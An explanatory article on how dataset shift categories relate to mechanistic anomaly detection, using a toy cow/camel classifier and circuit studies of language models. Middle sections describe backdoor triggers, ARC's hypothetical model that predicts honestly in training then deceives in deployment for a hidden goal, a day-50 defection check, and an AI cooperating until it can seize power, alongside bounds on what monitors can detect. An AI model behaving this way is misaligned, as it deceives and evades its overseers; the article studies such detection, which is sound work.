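# How covariate, label, concept and semantic shift relate to changes in a model's internal mechanism

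## What are the kinds of dataset shift, and what is a mechanism-level anomaly?

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data it receives in use. The term dates from the 2009 book *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, which gives the example of a spam filter that takes a few years to develop, by which time the spam has changed. Researchers classify shifts by what changed in the data: the inputs, how often each class occurs, the meaning of the labels, or the list of classes. Mechanistic anomaly detection, a newer line of work from AI safety, examines the model instead. It aims to establish whether a model produced an output for an internal reason that is unusual compared with its reasons on inputs where people trust its behaviour. The two fields developed their vocabularies separately, and several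 words mean different things in each.

### The joint distribution and four ways it can change

A classifier maps an input X, such as a photograph or an email, to one class from a fixed list. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine which function it computes, until its outputs mostly match the correct labels Y on a set of examples. The joint distribution P(X,Y) records how often each combination of input and correct label occurs. It splits in two ways:

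P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y)

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift as any case where P_tr(X,Y) ≠ P_te(X,Y). Here X is the input, Y is the class label, "tr" stands for training and "te" for testing or deployment. The joint distribution P(X,Y) can be written in two ways, and the paper links each to a causal direction. P(Y|X) · P(X) fits problems where X causes Y, such as credit card fraud, where the customer's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. P(X|Y) · P(Y) fits problems where Y causes X, such as medical diagnosis, where the disease causes the symptoms.

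Covariate shift is a change in the inputs alone ("covariate" is the statistician's word for an input variable):

P_te(X) ≠ P_tr(X), while P_te(Y|X) = P_tr(Y|X)

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. Darkness changes the images but not which objects are pedestrians. Blurred cameras and unexpectedly heavy fog have the same effect. Moreno-Torres and colleagues also construct a small numerical example with one input variable x. The training inputs cluster around −2 and 2, the test inputs around −1 and 1, and the probability of the positive class is 1/(1 + exp(−x/0.2)) throughout. The test inputs therefore fall nearer to zero, where the two classes are almost equally likely. A model that had learned this rule exactly would need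 no correction, but it would still make more mistakes on the test inputs than on the training inputs.

Label shift is a change in how often each class occurs, while each class goes on looking the same:

P_te(Y) ≠ P_tr(Y), while P_te(X|Y) = P_tr(X|Y)

The textbook *Machine Learning Q and AI* describes a spam classifier trained on data that are half spam, although only 10 per cent of real email is spam. Suppose a phrase is nine times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. A message with that phrase has a 90 per cent chance of being spam in the training data, but in real email the chance is (0.1 × 9)/(0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1), or 50 per cent. Label shift therefore usually changes P(Y|X) too, even though the content of spam stays the same.

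Concept shift is a change in the correct labelling. In its pure form the inputs stay put:

P_te(Y|X) ≠ P_tr(Y|X), while P_te(X) = P_tr(X)

If a subscriber used to welcome a newsletter but now reports it as junk, the correct label has changed even though the message is identical. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give a numerical example in which the positive class changes from all values above zero to those between about −2 and 2, while the inputs stay the same.

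Semantic shift is the arrival of classes that training did not include. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) writes the condition in terms of the two lists of labels:

Y_te ∩ Y_tr = ∅

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier for dogs and cats that receives a picture of a fox, so neither of its two possible outputs is right.

Real changes often combine several of these. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases where both factors of the joint distribution change, calling them "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". Research on such combinations has continued. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) analyses a type of shift that includes both covariate and label shift, and notes criticism that assuming purely one or the other is too narrow for common tasks. It also lists "population drift" as a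 synonym for covariate shift, and "prior probability shift" and "target shift" as synonyms for label shift.

### Near and far out-of-distribution data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) loosely describes any input that comes from a distribution other than the training one. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observe that researchers agree on counting new classes as OOD but have no consensus about covariate shift. Some benchmarks leave out restyled images of familiar classes, and others expect a detector to reject them, even though a model should ideally be able to handle them. Yang, Zhou and Liu count such images as in-distribution and divide the new classes into near and far OOD.

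The standard illustration uses public image collections. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration* (Tian, Shen and colleagues, 2021) uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, as the training data. CIFAR-100, which contains similar-looking photographs of other things, is the near case, and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, is the far case. Near inputs are generally harder to detect. SVHN differs from the training data in style as well as content, so moving from near to far usually changes both at once. Adding noise or blur to the CIFAR-10 photographs gives covariate shift with no new classes.

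The boundary between known and new classes is not sharp. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares it to the puzzle of how many grains can be removed from a heap before it stops being a heap. In some benchmarks, "African bush elephant" counts as a new class even though "African elephant" is a training class. A picture labelled "athlete" also counts as new, even though the athlete is wearing a T-shirt and "T-shirt" is a training class. The paper therefore measures the degree of shift instead of treating it as yes or no.

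### Competing usages

Researchers still don't use the terms for dataset shift consistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues complained in 2012 that authors used several names for the same idea and also used the same name for different ideas. They found "concept shift" used to mean dataset shift in general. They also found definitions of covariate shift that require P(Y|X) to stay the same and one that requires it to change.

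The term "concept shift" causes the most confusion. Tian and colleagues first define it strictly, as a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) fixed. They then note that in images this rarely happens without some change in P(X), relax the condition to P_te(X) ≈ P_tr(X), and give CIFAR-100 as an example, where "concept shift" means new classes. Tamang and colleagues treat "concept/semantic shift" as a single term, define it as a change in P(Y|X) whether or not P(X) changes, and illustrate it with the fox. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines "semantic shift" with the formula that Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve for concept shift, including the condition that P(X) stays the same, but applies it to categories the model has never encountered. Taken literally, that condition would require the training data to contain images of those categories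 under other labels. The paper's benchmark does not meet this condition.

The formula fits new classes badly for a mathematical reason. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that a change in P(Y|X) is ill-defined on inputs to which the training distribution gives no probability. If no foxes occurred in training, one can assign P_tr(Y|X) any value on fox pictures without altering the training distribution, so there is no defined training labelling to compare the new one with. Covariate shift can have the same problem. When a model trained only on daytime images moves to night scenes, the training data cannot establish that the labelling stayed the same, so that claim rests on what people know about pedestrians.

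Chen and Xia repair the definition by comparing neighbours. They pair training inputs with deployment inputs so that the total distance between partners is small, using a method called entropic optimal transport, whose entropy term also makes the pairing unique. Calling that pairing γ*, they define concept shift as

E over pairs (x_tr, x_te) from γ* of W₁( P_tr(Y|x_tr), P_te(Y|x_te) )

where W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution of labels into the other. When the two input distributions coincide, each input has one definite label and the entropy term is zero, this reduces to the average difference between the old label and the new one at the same input. The price is a dependence on how one measures distance between inputs, and for photographs no choice is obviously right.

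Researchers who work with images often replace these formulas with definitions based on splitting the image into parts. Long and colleagues write an image as x = f(s, c) and its label as y = g(s), where s is the semantic content and c is everything else. A semantic shift occurs when s takes a value outside the training range, and a covariate shift occurs when c does. What belongs to s depends on the list of labels. Long and colleagues point out that beach and snow are classes in the large ImageNet-21K collection but backgrounds elsewhere. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) builds this dependence into its definition, where the semantic variables are exactly the input variables that affect the correct output for the training classes.

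Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, use spatial frequencies to distinguish semantic from covariate shift. A blurring filter separates an image's broad shapes (low frequencies) from its fine detail (high frequencies). They call a shift semantic if the distribution of broad shapes changes but the detail that accompanies a given shape does not, and covariate if the reverse is true. This definition suits sensor noise, their main concern, but it fits the night-time camera that Hodge and colleagues use to explain covariate shift less well. Darkening a whole picture alters its low frequencies, so that example would not qualify as covariate shift here.

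From here on, the four terms have the meanings given with the formulas above. New classes count as semantic shift, even where an author calls them "concept shift". A change in P(Y|X) caused only by changed class frequencies, as in the spam calculation, counts as label shift. "Near" and "far" describe inputs from new classes.

### An unusual reason for an output

These definitions refer only to inputs and correct labels, not to the model, so they would apply even if nobody had trained a classifier.

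In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies theoretical problems in AI safety, proposed a different sort of comparison as part of a plan for telling real events from tampered sensor readings. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a search for inputs that the model processes in an unusual way, whereas ordinary anomaly detection searches for inputs that are unusual in themselves. The two methods can flag different inputs, since a model may process a strange input in its normal way and an ordinary-looking one abnormally.

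Mechanistic anomaly detection needs a model, a trusted set of inputs on which people assume the model behaves normally, and untrusted inputs. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) describe a defender who receives a network with trained weights w* and a trusted set of examples, but knows nothing about how the network was trained. For each new input x, the defender must decide whether the output f(x) arises from mechanisms active on the trusted set or from mechanisms absent there. Normality is thus relative to the trusted set. Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels (2024), in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, add that the defender may have untrusted inputs to learn from but no labels marking which are anomalous. With such labels, the problem would become ordinary supervised learning.

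Keenan and colleagues illustrate the idea with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training. Their image classifier outputs "airplane" when a picture has the features of an aeroplane, and also whenever it contains a small checkerboard pattern. The output is the same in both cases, but different internal mechanisms produce it. Cases without an attacker are subtler. ARC suggests a language model that writes a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong. The model may lack the fact, or it may have the fact and represent the character as ignorant of it, and the story's wording may not show which.

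In practice, an odd input is hard to distinguish from odd processing. The detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* use a model's internal features to flag test points that "differ substantially from the training environment". That description would also fit a night-time photograph given to a model trained on daytime photographs.

### Two senses of "mechanism"

The two literatures usually mean different things by "mechanism". The web tutorial *Dataset Shifts* lists changes in the mechanism that produces the data as a common cause of shift. This data-generating mechanism is a process in the world, such as how a disease causes symptoms, how spammers write, or how a camera turns light into pixels. A model's internal mechanism is the part of its computation responsible for its output on a given input.

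Medical diagnosis shows how the data-generating process differs from the model's computation. The disease causes the symptoms, so the causal arrow runs from Y to X, but the classifier computes a predicted disease from the symptoms. If the disease becomes more common, the data-generating process changes while the classifier's weights stay the same. A backdoor, by contrast, gives a model a second way to reach the label "airplane" without any change in real airplanes.

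The data-generating sense at least has formulas behind it. For the internal one, Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted formal definition of an "anomalous mechanism" exists, and they consider finding one arguably the biggest part of the problem. ARC was equally frank that it lacked an adequate notion of "explanation". Experimenters therefore work with measurable stand-ins:

- Activations are the numbers that a network computes at its internal layers for a given input. A detector can record them on the trusted set and flag inputs whose activations lie far from the recorded ones.
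- Attribution measures how much an input feature, a component of the network or a reference example contributes to an output. Keenan and colleagues attribute outputs to trusted examples. They perturb the weights slightly, many times over, and check whether the model's error on the new input rises and falls together with its error on the trusted ones.
- A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that accounts for its behaviour on some task. This comes closest to the everyday meaning of "mechanism". Tracing circuits in full remains intractable for large models, as Keenan and colleagues note.

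A detector gives each input a score, and most papers summarise these scores with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged as the alarm threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. Suppose three anomalies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two normal inputs score 0.5 and 0.3. The anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC depends heavily on which normal inputs the experimenter picked. If every anomaly contains a checkerboard and no normal input does, a detector that only recognises checkerboards will have an AUROC of 1.

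## What can new data change inside a model whose weights are fixed?

Most models keep the same weights after training, while the data they receive keeps changing. New data can change the values inside such a network, but not the functions it computes. This limits what "the mechanism changed" can mean and how much anyone can learn about a shift by looking inside the model. A toy model with four input bits can illustrate both limits.

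Suppose the model labels pictures of cows and camels, answering "yes" for a cow and "no" for a camel. The first bit, s, is 1 if the animal is a cow, so the correct label is simply s. The background bit b is 1 for pasture and 0 for desert. The tint bit c is 1 if the picture has a yellow cast, and the tag bit t is 1 if there is a small sticker in the corner. The model stores the last three bits, discards s, and answers "yes" if b or t is 1:

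Z = T(s, b, c, t) = (b, c, t)

output = b OR t

Z is the model's internal state and T is the function that produces it. In training, s is 1 half the time, b matches s 95 per cent of the time, and c and t are always 0. The model relies entirely on the background, b, so it is right 95 per cent of the time. It stores the tint but never uses it. The link from t to the answer might be a backdoor or an accident of the starting weights. Either way, it doesn't affect the model's answers on the training data or on the trusted set, which is drawn from the same data.

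### One input or a whole population

Covariate, label, concept and semantic shift are all differences between distributions, so a single input cannot have "shifted". For example, pictures of a camel on pasture, with no tint or sticker, make up 2.5 per cent of the training data, but would make up 25 per cent if the animals later appeared on either background at random. Nobody could tell from one such picture which distribution it came from.

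A mechanism-level anomaly concerns a single input, judged against a model and a trusted dataset. Given a function f and a new input x*, ARC tries to explain f(x*) − E[f], the gap between the output on x* and the average output on the trusted data. It asks how much of that gap comes from the reasons that make f vary on the trusted data.

In the toy model, the average answer is 0.5 and b accounts for all the variation. A "yes" counts as 1, which is 0.5 above the average. If the picture shows pasture, b accounts for the whole 0.5. If it shows desert and has a sticker, b alone would have put the answer 0.5 below the average, so the sticker must account for a difference of 1. One such example is enough to establish that this "yes" is anomalous.

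Whether the model reaches an answer for its usual reason doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. The toy model gives a wrong "yes" for its usual reason when a camel stands on pasture. It gives a correct "yes" for an unusual reason when a cow stands in the desert and the picture has a sticker. Keenan and colleagues assume that the defender has no true labels for new inputs, so their detector uses the label the model predicted.

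### What "the mechanism changed" can mean

Because the weights are fixed in deployment, T is the same function before and after any shift, and only its inputs can change. ARC argues that the weights "screen off" the training process, so it should be possible to explain what a model does from its weights and the properties of the input distribution, without mentioning how it was trained. A later ARC post, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a planned method that would estimate a model's behaviour from structure found in the model together with a description of the relevant inputs.

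So a report that a fixed model's mechanism changed can mean at most that a different part of the same computation produced the output. Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, gave an example in an interview with Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP. In his example, an AI checks every day whether it is before day 50 and behaves well if it is. Training covers only the first 40 days, so the check always passes during training, and a full explanation of the good behaviour would have to include that fact as a step. On day 50 the check fails and the explanation no longer holds, though the code is unchanged. The sticker has the same effect in the toy model, where "t is always 0" is a hidden step in any explanation of why the answers follow the background.

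Different mechanisms may use the same components of a network. ARC imagines a video-prediction model with a hidden goal. The model predicts accurately in training because accuracy keeps it in use, then gives deliberately false predictions in deployment to advance the goal. In training, its predictions vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays constant. In deployment, they vary because its strategy varies, and possibly because that decision does too. ARC hopes a detector could pick up this difference.

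An unused link such as the one from t exists in the weights before any sticker appears, so a defender could look for it there. ARC distinguishes this from detecting an attack as it happens. Participants in the Trojan Detection Challenge receive only a model and must determine whether it contains a backdoor. In attack detection, which ARC expects to be "radically easier", the defender also sees the input that triggers the backdoor and only has to recognise it. Only attack detection counts as detecting mechanism-level anomalies in the sense used here, because the anomaly arises when an input activates the dormant link.

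### When the world's mechanism changes instead

The phrase "mechanistic anomaly" also has a meaning that involves no trained network. Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, study odd entries in tables of data and ask whether someone recorded a value wrongly or the process behind it really changed. They represent each quantity twice, as a true value v* and a recorded value v:

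- Normally, v* = f(causes of v, noise), and v = v*.
- In a measurement anomaly, v* still follows f, but an arbitrary value replaces v.
- In a mechanistic anomaly, an arbitrary value replaces v*, and v records it faithfully.

The two differ in whether the change spreads to other quantities. Suppose a pressure gauge in a factory gives a strange reading. If the pressure really changed, everything that depends on it should change too, but if the gauge is faulty, the downstream quantities will still fit the pressure expected from its causes. The method also favors explanations with fewer failures, so it chooses one bad gauge over two simultaneous changes in the physical process.

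Suhr and colleagues tried this on 5,000 New York taxi trips. One record listed 9.4 miles for a 0.2-minute ride, which implies more than three times the speed of sound. The fare was $2.50 and the start and end points were almost the same, so the method classified the distance as a measurement error. It classified two very short trips that cost $52 each as mechanistic anomalies. Both were charged the flat rate for Kennedy airport, which does not depend on distance or time, so a different pricing rule had produced those fares.

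Even in their setting, the two kinds of anomaly cannot always be told apart. A quantity with no downstream effects gives no evidence of which kind occurred. If both kinds draw their replacement values from the same distribution, even infinite data cannot separate them at that quantity. The method also needs a causal graph, and on data from a physical test rig it did better with the correct graph than with one learned from the data.

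By this definition, a network with fixed weights never has a mechanistic anomaly inside it. When a sticker appears, each internal value still follows from earlier values by the rule that the weights determine. Breaking one of those rules would require overwriting an internal value or editing the weights. The "yes" that the sticker causes is still a mechanism-level anomaly in this report's sense, even though it breaks none of those rules.

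A classifier also violates one of the method's assumptions. Suhr and colleagues require that recorded values have no effects of their own, and they note that this fails if a sensor reading feeds into a later mechanism. A classifier is such a mechanism, because it computes everything from the recorded values. If a faulty gauge and a real change in pressure produce the same number, and the other inputs match, the classifier performs the same computation in both cases.

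### How much an internal state can show

Since Z is computed from X, the states can differ between training and deployment only if the inputs do. One can make this precise with the total variation distance. For two distributions P and Q it is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same value. For any internal state Z = T(X),

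TV( P_te(Z), P_tr(Z) ) ≤ TV( P_te(X), P_tr(X) )

To prove the inequality, let B be any set of internal states. The state falls in B exactly when the input belongs to the set of inputs that T maps into B. The gap in probability for B therefore equals the gap for that set of inputs, which by definition cannot exceed the right-hand side.

This is a case of the data-processing inequality. As Luccioli (2025) explains in *Information theory in Lean*, processing the data from two distributions cannot make them easier to tell apart. This also holds when the processing is random, as when a language model samples its next word, provided that the same random rule applies to both distributions. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2023) gives that version for total variation, and adds that if the original data is kept alongside the processed data, the distance between the pairs exactly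 equals the distance between the originals. Recording activations along with inputs therefore gives a monitor distributions that are no further apart than those of the inputs alone.

Turgeman and Tirer (2025) point out in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* that each layer's features depend on the input only through the layer before. The data processing inequality therefore applies at every layer, so a difference between training and deployment data can shrink from one layer to the next but cannot grow.

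A detector that reads only the model's states is limited by how much those states differ between the two groups of inputs it has to tell apart. Let δ be the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of states. At any alarm threshold, the share of one group that the detector flags can exceed the share of the other by at most δ. Its AUROC is therefore at most ½ + δ − δ²/2, which is no better than chance when δ is 0.

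Detectors may still work better on activations than on inputs, because the inequality describes an ideal observer who knows both distributions exactly, while real detectors learn from limited samples. Turgeman and Tirer show the effect of limited samples in a classification problem. They study two classes of data that form round clouds in d dimensions, and a classifier that estimates the centre of each cloud from N examples and assigns new points to the nearer centre. They then project the data onto fewer dimensions, preserving the distance between the true centres and removing some of the irrelevant variation. This could never help an ideal classifier, but they prove that, with equally many examples of each class, it lowers their approximation of this classifier's error for every finite N.

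With 10 examples per class and class centres four standard deviations apart, the formula gives an error of about 30 per cent in 1,000 dimensions and about 10 per cent after a projection to 100. If the centres were known exactly, the error would be 2.3 per cent. This shows that a processed version of the data can be more useful in practice even though it contains no extra information. The result concerns classification with labelled examples, so it does not prove that activations help an anomaly detector.

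Activations can also help distinguish input changes that affect the answer from those that don't, a use the inequality does not measure. For example, a yellow tint and a sticker each flip one input bit that was constant in training, so someone who sees only the inputs has no reason to treat them differently. The network's structure shows that only one of the two bits feeds into the answer.

### Six changes to the same model

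In the toy model, we can calculate exactly what happens under each kind of shift. The distances in the table are total variation distances from the training data. For the new class, suppose every picture shows a horse, so s takes a third value, and half the pictures have a pasture background.

| Change in deployment | Accuracy | Share answered "yes" | Distance, inputs | Distance, stored bits | What carries each "yes" |
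|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 50% | 0 | 0 | b |
| Tint always 1 | 95% | 50% | 1 | 1 | b |
| Cows fall from 50% to 10% | 95% | 14% | 0.40 | 0.36 | b |
| Labels inverted | 5% | 50% | 0 | 0 | b |
| b independent of s | 50% | 50% | 0.45 | 0 | b |
| New class, b at random | 0% | 50% | 1 | 0 | b |
| Sticker on 2% of inputs | 94.1% | 51% | 0.02 | 0.02 | b for 49% of inputs, t alone for 1%, either one for 1% |

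The tint changes every stored state, since no picture in training had c = 1. A detector that compares these states with the trusted set could flag all of them, even though the answers, their accuracy and the role of the background stay the same. Xu concedes a similar problem in his interview with Filan. He hopes to flag any quantity that was effectively constant in training and then takes a new value, which would catch the day-50 check. But the same rule would flag a model for detecting that the year is 2024 if all its training data came from before 2023.

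When cows become rare, the states change because pasture becomes rarer too. The distance between the states is 0.36, below the 0.40 between the inputs, because the background does not always match the animal. Accuracy stays at 95 per cent, but only 68 per cent of the "yes" answers are now correct, compared with 95 per cent in training. The model still produces each of these answers through b.

Inverting the labels, as if people had swapped the words "cow" and "camel", makes the model wrong 95 per cent of the time. Because the inputs and weights are unchanged, the model's internal states must be unchanged too, so monitoring the inputs or the states could not detect the shift.

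When the background stops following the animal, the inputs change but the stored bits again do not. A monitor with access to both s and b could detect that they no longer match, but the model discards s, and pasture still appears in half the pictures. The change affects how well the stored b predicts the label. No horse pictures occurred in training, so for the horses the distance between the inputs is 1, the maximum, while the distance between the stored states is 0. The model calls half the horses cows and half camels, producing each answer exactly as it did in training. If the model also stored s, its states would reflect both changes, even if its answers still depended only on b and t.

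The sticker is the only change in the table that gives some answers a new cause. Of the 2 per cent of pictures that have one, half show desert, and these receive a "yes" only because of the sticker. Accuracy drops only from 95 to 94.1 per cent. The distance between the training and deployment populations is just 0.02, so the AUROC for telling their states apart cannot exceed about 0.52, and a population-level test could easily miss the change. Between pictures with stickers and those without, however, the distance is 1, and a detector that reads t separates them perfectly.

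In the other half of the pictures with stickers, the background is pasture, so b and t would each be enough for a "yes". ARC lists a similar natural case, in which a language model outputs that at least one of two propositions is true, and the reason may be that it believes the first or that it believes the second. When both sufficient causes are present, deleting one at a time does not show which one produced the answer, because the answer stays "yes" whichever one is deleted.

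ARC's proposed test considers every set of reasons that explains at least a share 1 − ε of the behaviour on the trusted data, where ε is a small allowance for bad reasons that may have slipped in. It flags a new input if any of those sets fails to explain the output. In the toy model every such set must include b, so the test passes a picture with pasture and a sticker but flags one with desert and a sticker. A detector that only looks for unfamiliar states would flag both.

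The categories of dataset shift do not predict any of these effects. Because s is part of the input, the correct label for a given cow or camel picture changes only when the labels are inverted. The tint, the random backgrounds and the stickers therefore all count as covariate shift, as does the fall in the number of cows, which is also label shift. Yet the tint changes every state but no answers, the random backgrounds cut accuracy to 50 per cent without changing the distribution of states, and the stickers change what causes a few of the answers.

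### Unusual inputs and unusual mechanisms

ARC's distinction between unusual inputs and unusual processing gives four combinations, which the toy model and Xu's examples from the interview with Filan can fill:

| | Usual mechanism | Unusual mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual input** | A cow on pasture, answered "yes" because of the background | An AI that defects on one in a billion inputs drawn from its training distribution |
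| **Unusual input** | A tinted picture; two numbers larger than any in training, added by the same algorithm | A desert picture with a sticker; day 50 in an AI trained only up to day 40 |

A deterministic model with fixed weights does the same thing whenever it receives the same input, so inputs in the trusted set, whose mechanisms are normal by assumption, cannot trigger an unusual mechanism later. Other usual inputs can, because a trusted set is only a sample and can miss rare cases. Suppose one training picture in a billion had a sticker after all. A trusted set of a million pictures would then have a 99.9 per cent chance of containing no stickers. When a sticker later turns up in deployment, the data have not shifted, but the "yes" comes from a mechanism that is absent from the trusted set.

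For such cases, Xu proposes flagging every mechanism that did not appear in the trusted set. He argues that if new inputs come from the same distribution, a trusted set of n examples should keep the false alarm rate at around 1/n. A single harmless but rare mechanism that occurs with probability p causes a false alarm if it is absent from all n trusted examples and appears in the next input. The chance of this is p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most about 1/(2.7n), or one in 2.7 million for a trusted set of a million examples.

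However, the chances add up when there are many rare mechanisms. ARC gives an extreme case in which a billion equally important factors produce the same normal behaviour. Its test could not then distinguish any one of them from equally rare tampering. Xu's estimate is therefore reassuring only if a model's ordinary behaviour depends on a manageable number of mechanisms.

The number of mechanisms depends on how finely one describes them. Xu counts adding unfamiliar numbers as normal because the algorithm is the same. Filan objects that almost anything can count as the same under a general enough description. A commander facing a first mutiny may be applying familiar principles of reasoning to a new problem, but an AI that cooperates until it can seize power is also following one policy throughout, if that policy is described generally enough.

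The toy model has the same ambiguity. The description "answer yes if b or t is 1" covers pictures with and without stickers, and none of the model's answers is anomalous under it. The stickers count as triggering a new mechanism only if the description specifies which bit produced the answer.

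## Does the computation stay the same when only style or format changes?

Covariate shift changes the inputs but not the correct answers. In the four-bit example, the yellow tint alters every stored state, but the model still produces the same answers in the same way. Trained networks keep the same computation only sometimes. When researchers rewrote sums such as "44 + 22" in words, most of the neurons responsible for the answer changed. When others added an extra repeated name to a sentence, the model went on using the same parts.

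### Three possibilities and a way to compare circuits

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a language model might handle a new prompt format. The same components may do the same job, they may behave differently, or other components may take over.

To find out which occurs, researchers locate the circuit for each format and compare the results. In a language model the components are usually attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons), which transform the information at each position. An MLP block contains thousands of individual neurons. The components are the nodes of the circuit, and its edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. The usual measure of overlap between two circuits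 A and B is the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap between two circuits is the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It is 0 if they share nothing and 1 if they are identical. A high value means that other components have not replaced the original ones, but the shared components may not do the same job in both circuits.

### A circuit that outlived its algorithm

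Nainani and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Anna and Tom reached the station, Tom handed a ticket to". The correct next word is "Anna", the indirect object. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced this task to a circuit of 26 attention heads and described the circuit as a three-step algorithm: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

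The 2024 experiment repeated the other name as well, for instance by inserting "Anna was late" before Tom hands over the ticket. The algorithm discards repeated names, so it has none left to choose, yet GPT-2 small still favoured the right name about 89 per cent of the time. Another variant mentioned the right name three times. The table gives the logit difference, which is the log-probability of the right name minus that of the wrong one.

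| Prompt | Whole model | Original circuit alone | Newly traced circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name twice, right name once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Both names twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Wrong name twice, right name three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit did better on the altered prompts when run alone than inside the whole model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test procedure, which isolates a circuit by replacing the contribution of every route outside it with that route's average value. In the original circuit, only the second mention of the wrong name had a route to the heads that detect repetition. With the other routes averaged out, those heads could not detect that the right name was also repeated, so the circuit could suppress only the wrong name. One of the suppressing heads attended more than twice as much to the wrong name as to the right one in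 the isolated circuit, but about equally to both in the whole model.

The researchers then traced a new circuit for each variant. Both new circuits contained all 26 heads and 110 edges of the original, plus 10 edges for each extra mention of the right name. The edge overlap was therefore 92 per cent (110 of 120) for the first variant and 85 per cent (110 of 130) for the second. The search started from the original circuit, which makes overlap more likely, but the researchers also measured the effects of the model's other heads and found none worth adding.

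This is closest to a case where the same components do the same job on more inputs. Heads that suppress repeated names now receive both names and partly suppress the correct one, which fits the drop in the model's score from 3.48 to 2.12. The three-step description of the model's normal behaviour does not cover the new prompts, even though the model uses the same heads on them.

### Arithmetic in digits and in words

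A larger test gave the opposite result. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), de Varda, Pandey and colleagues gave 13 language models the same 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits, English, Spanish and Italian. They located the responsible neurons by comparing each problem x, such as 44 + 22, with a version x′ in which the signs are flipped, such as 44 − 22. Each neuron i received the score

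attribution of i = (a_i(x) − a_i(x′)) · ∂M/∂a_i

Here a_i is the neuron's activation, and M measures how strongly the model prefers the answer it gave to x over the answer it gave to x′. The derivative, evaluated on x′, is the rate at which M changes with the activation. The product therefore estimates how much M would change if the neuron's activation on x′ were replaced with its activation on x. Because M uses the model's own answers, right or wrong, the method also works in formats where the model is usually wrong. The circuit for a format is the 1 per cent of MLP neurons with the highest average scores.

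| Format | Median accuracy | Mean Jaccard overlap with the digit circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | 1 |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

The overlap of 0.145 is far above the 0.005 or so expected from two random selections of 1 per cent, but it means that only about a quarter of the neurons in the digit circuit also belong to the English one. If problems in digits are the trusted set, problems in words are a covariate shift, since 44 plus 22 is 66 in any notation, and that shift replaces most of the neurons in the circuit.

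Models with more overlap also generalized better. Across the 13 models, the correlation between overlap and accuracy was 0.75 for English, 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though the Italian result is not statistically significant with so few models. De Varda and colleagues also added up the attribution scores of the digit-circuit neurons on each problem. Accuracy on problems written in words was close to zero when this total was low. It rose with the total, but the models still made many mistakes even when the total was high.

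To check that the neurons matter causally, the team overwrote the neurons' activations during the sign-flipped problem with those from the original. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, the more this restored the original preference, the more likely the model was to have solved the problem. Overwriting random neurons gave much weaker correlations. A circuit traced only on digit problems that Llama-3.1-8B had got wrong was almost no use for predicting the model's accuracy on problems written in words.

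In these experiments an unusual mechanism often accompanied an error, but the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities, a measure of its uncertainty, was a warning sign that was easier to compute. Entropy explained slightly more of the variation in correctness than the circuit did in English (11.9 against 11.0 per cent, in Llama-3.1-8B) and much more in Spanish (20.4 against 5.3 per cent). De Varda and colleagues also stress that they identified neurons, not the procedure those neurons carry out. Two formats could use different neurons to carry out the same steps.

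### How similar is similar enough?

Sun's (2025) *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a circuit persists with a matter of degree. Where an ordinary circuit either includes or excludes an edge, Sun's "soft circuit" gives every edge e a number, the average increase in error when one removes that edge:

c(e) = E[ L(M without e) − L(M) ]

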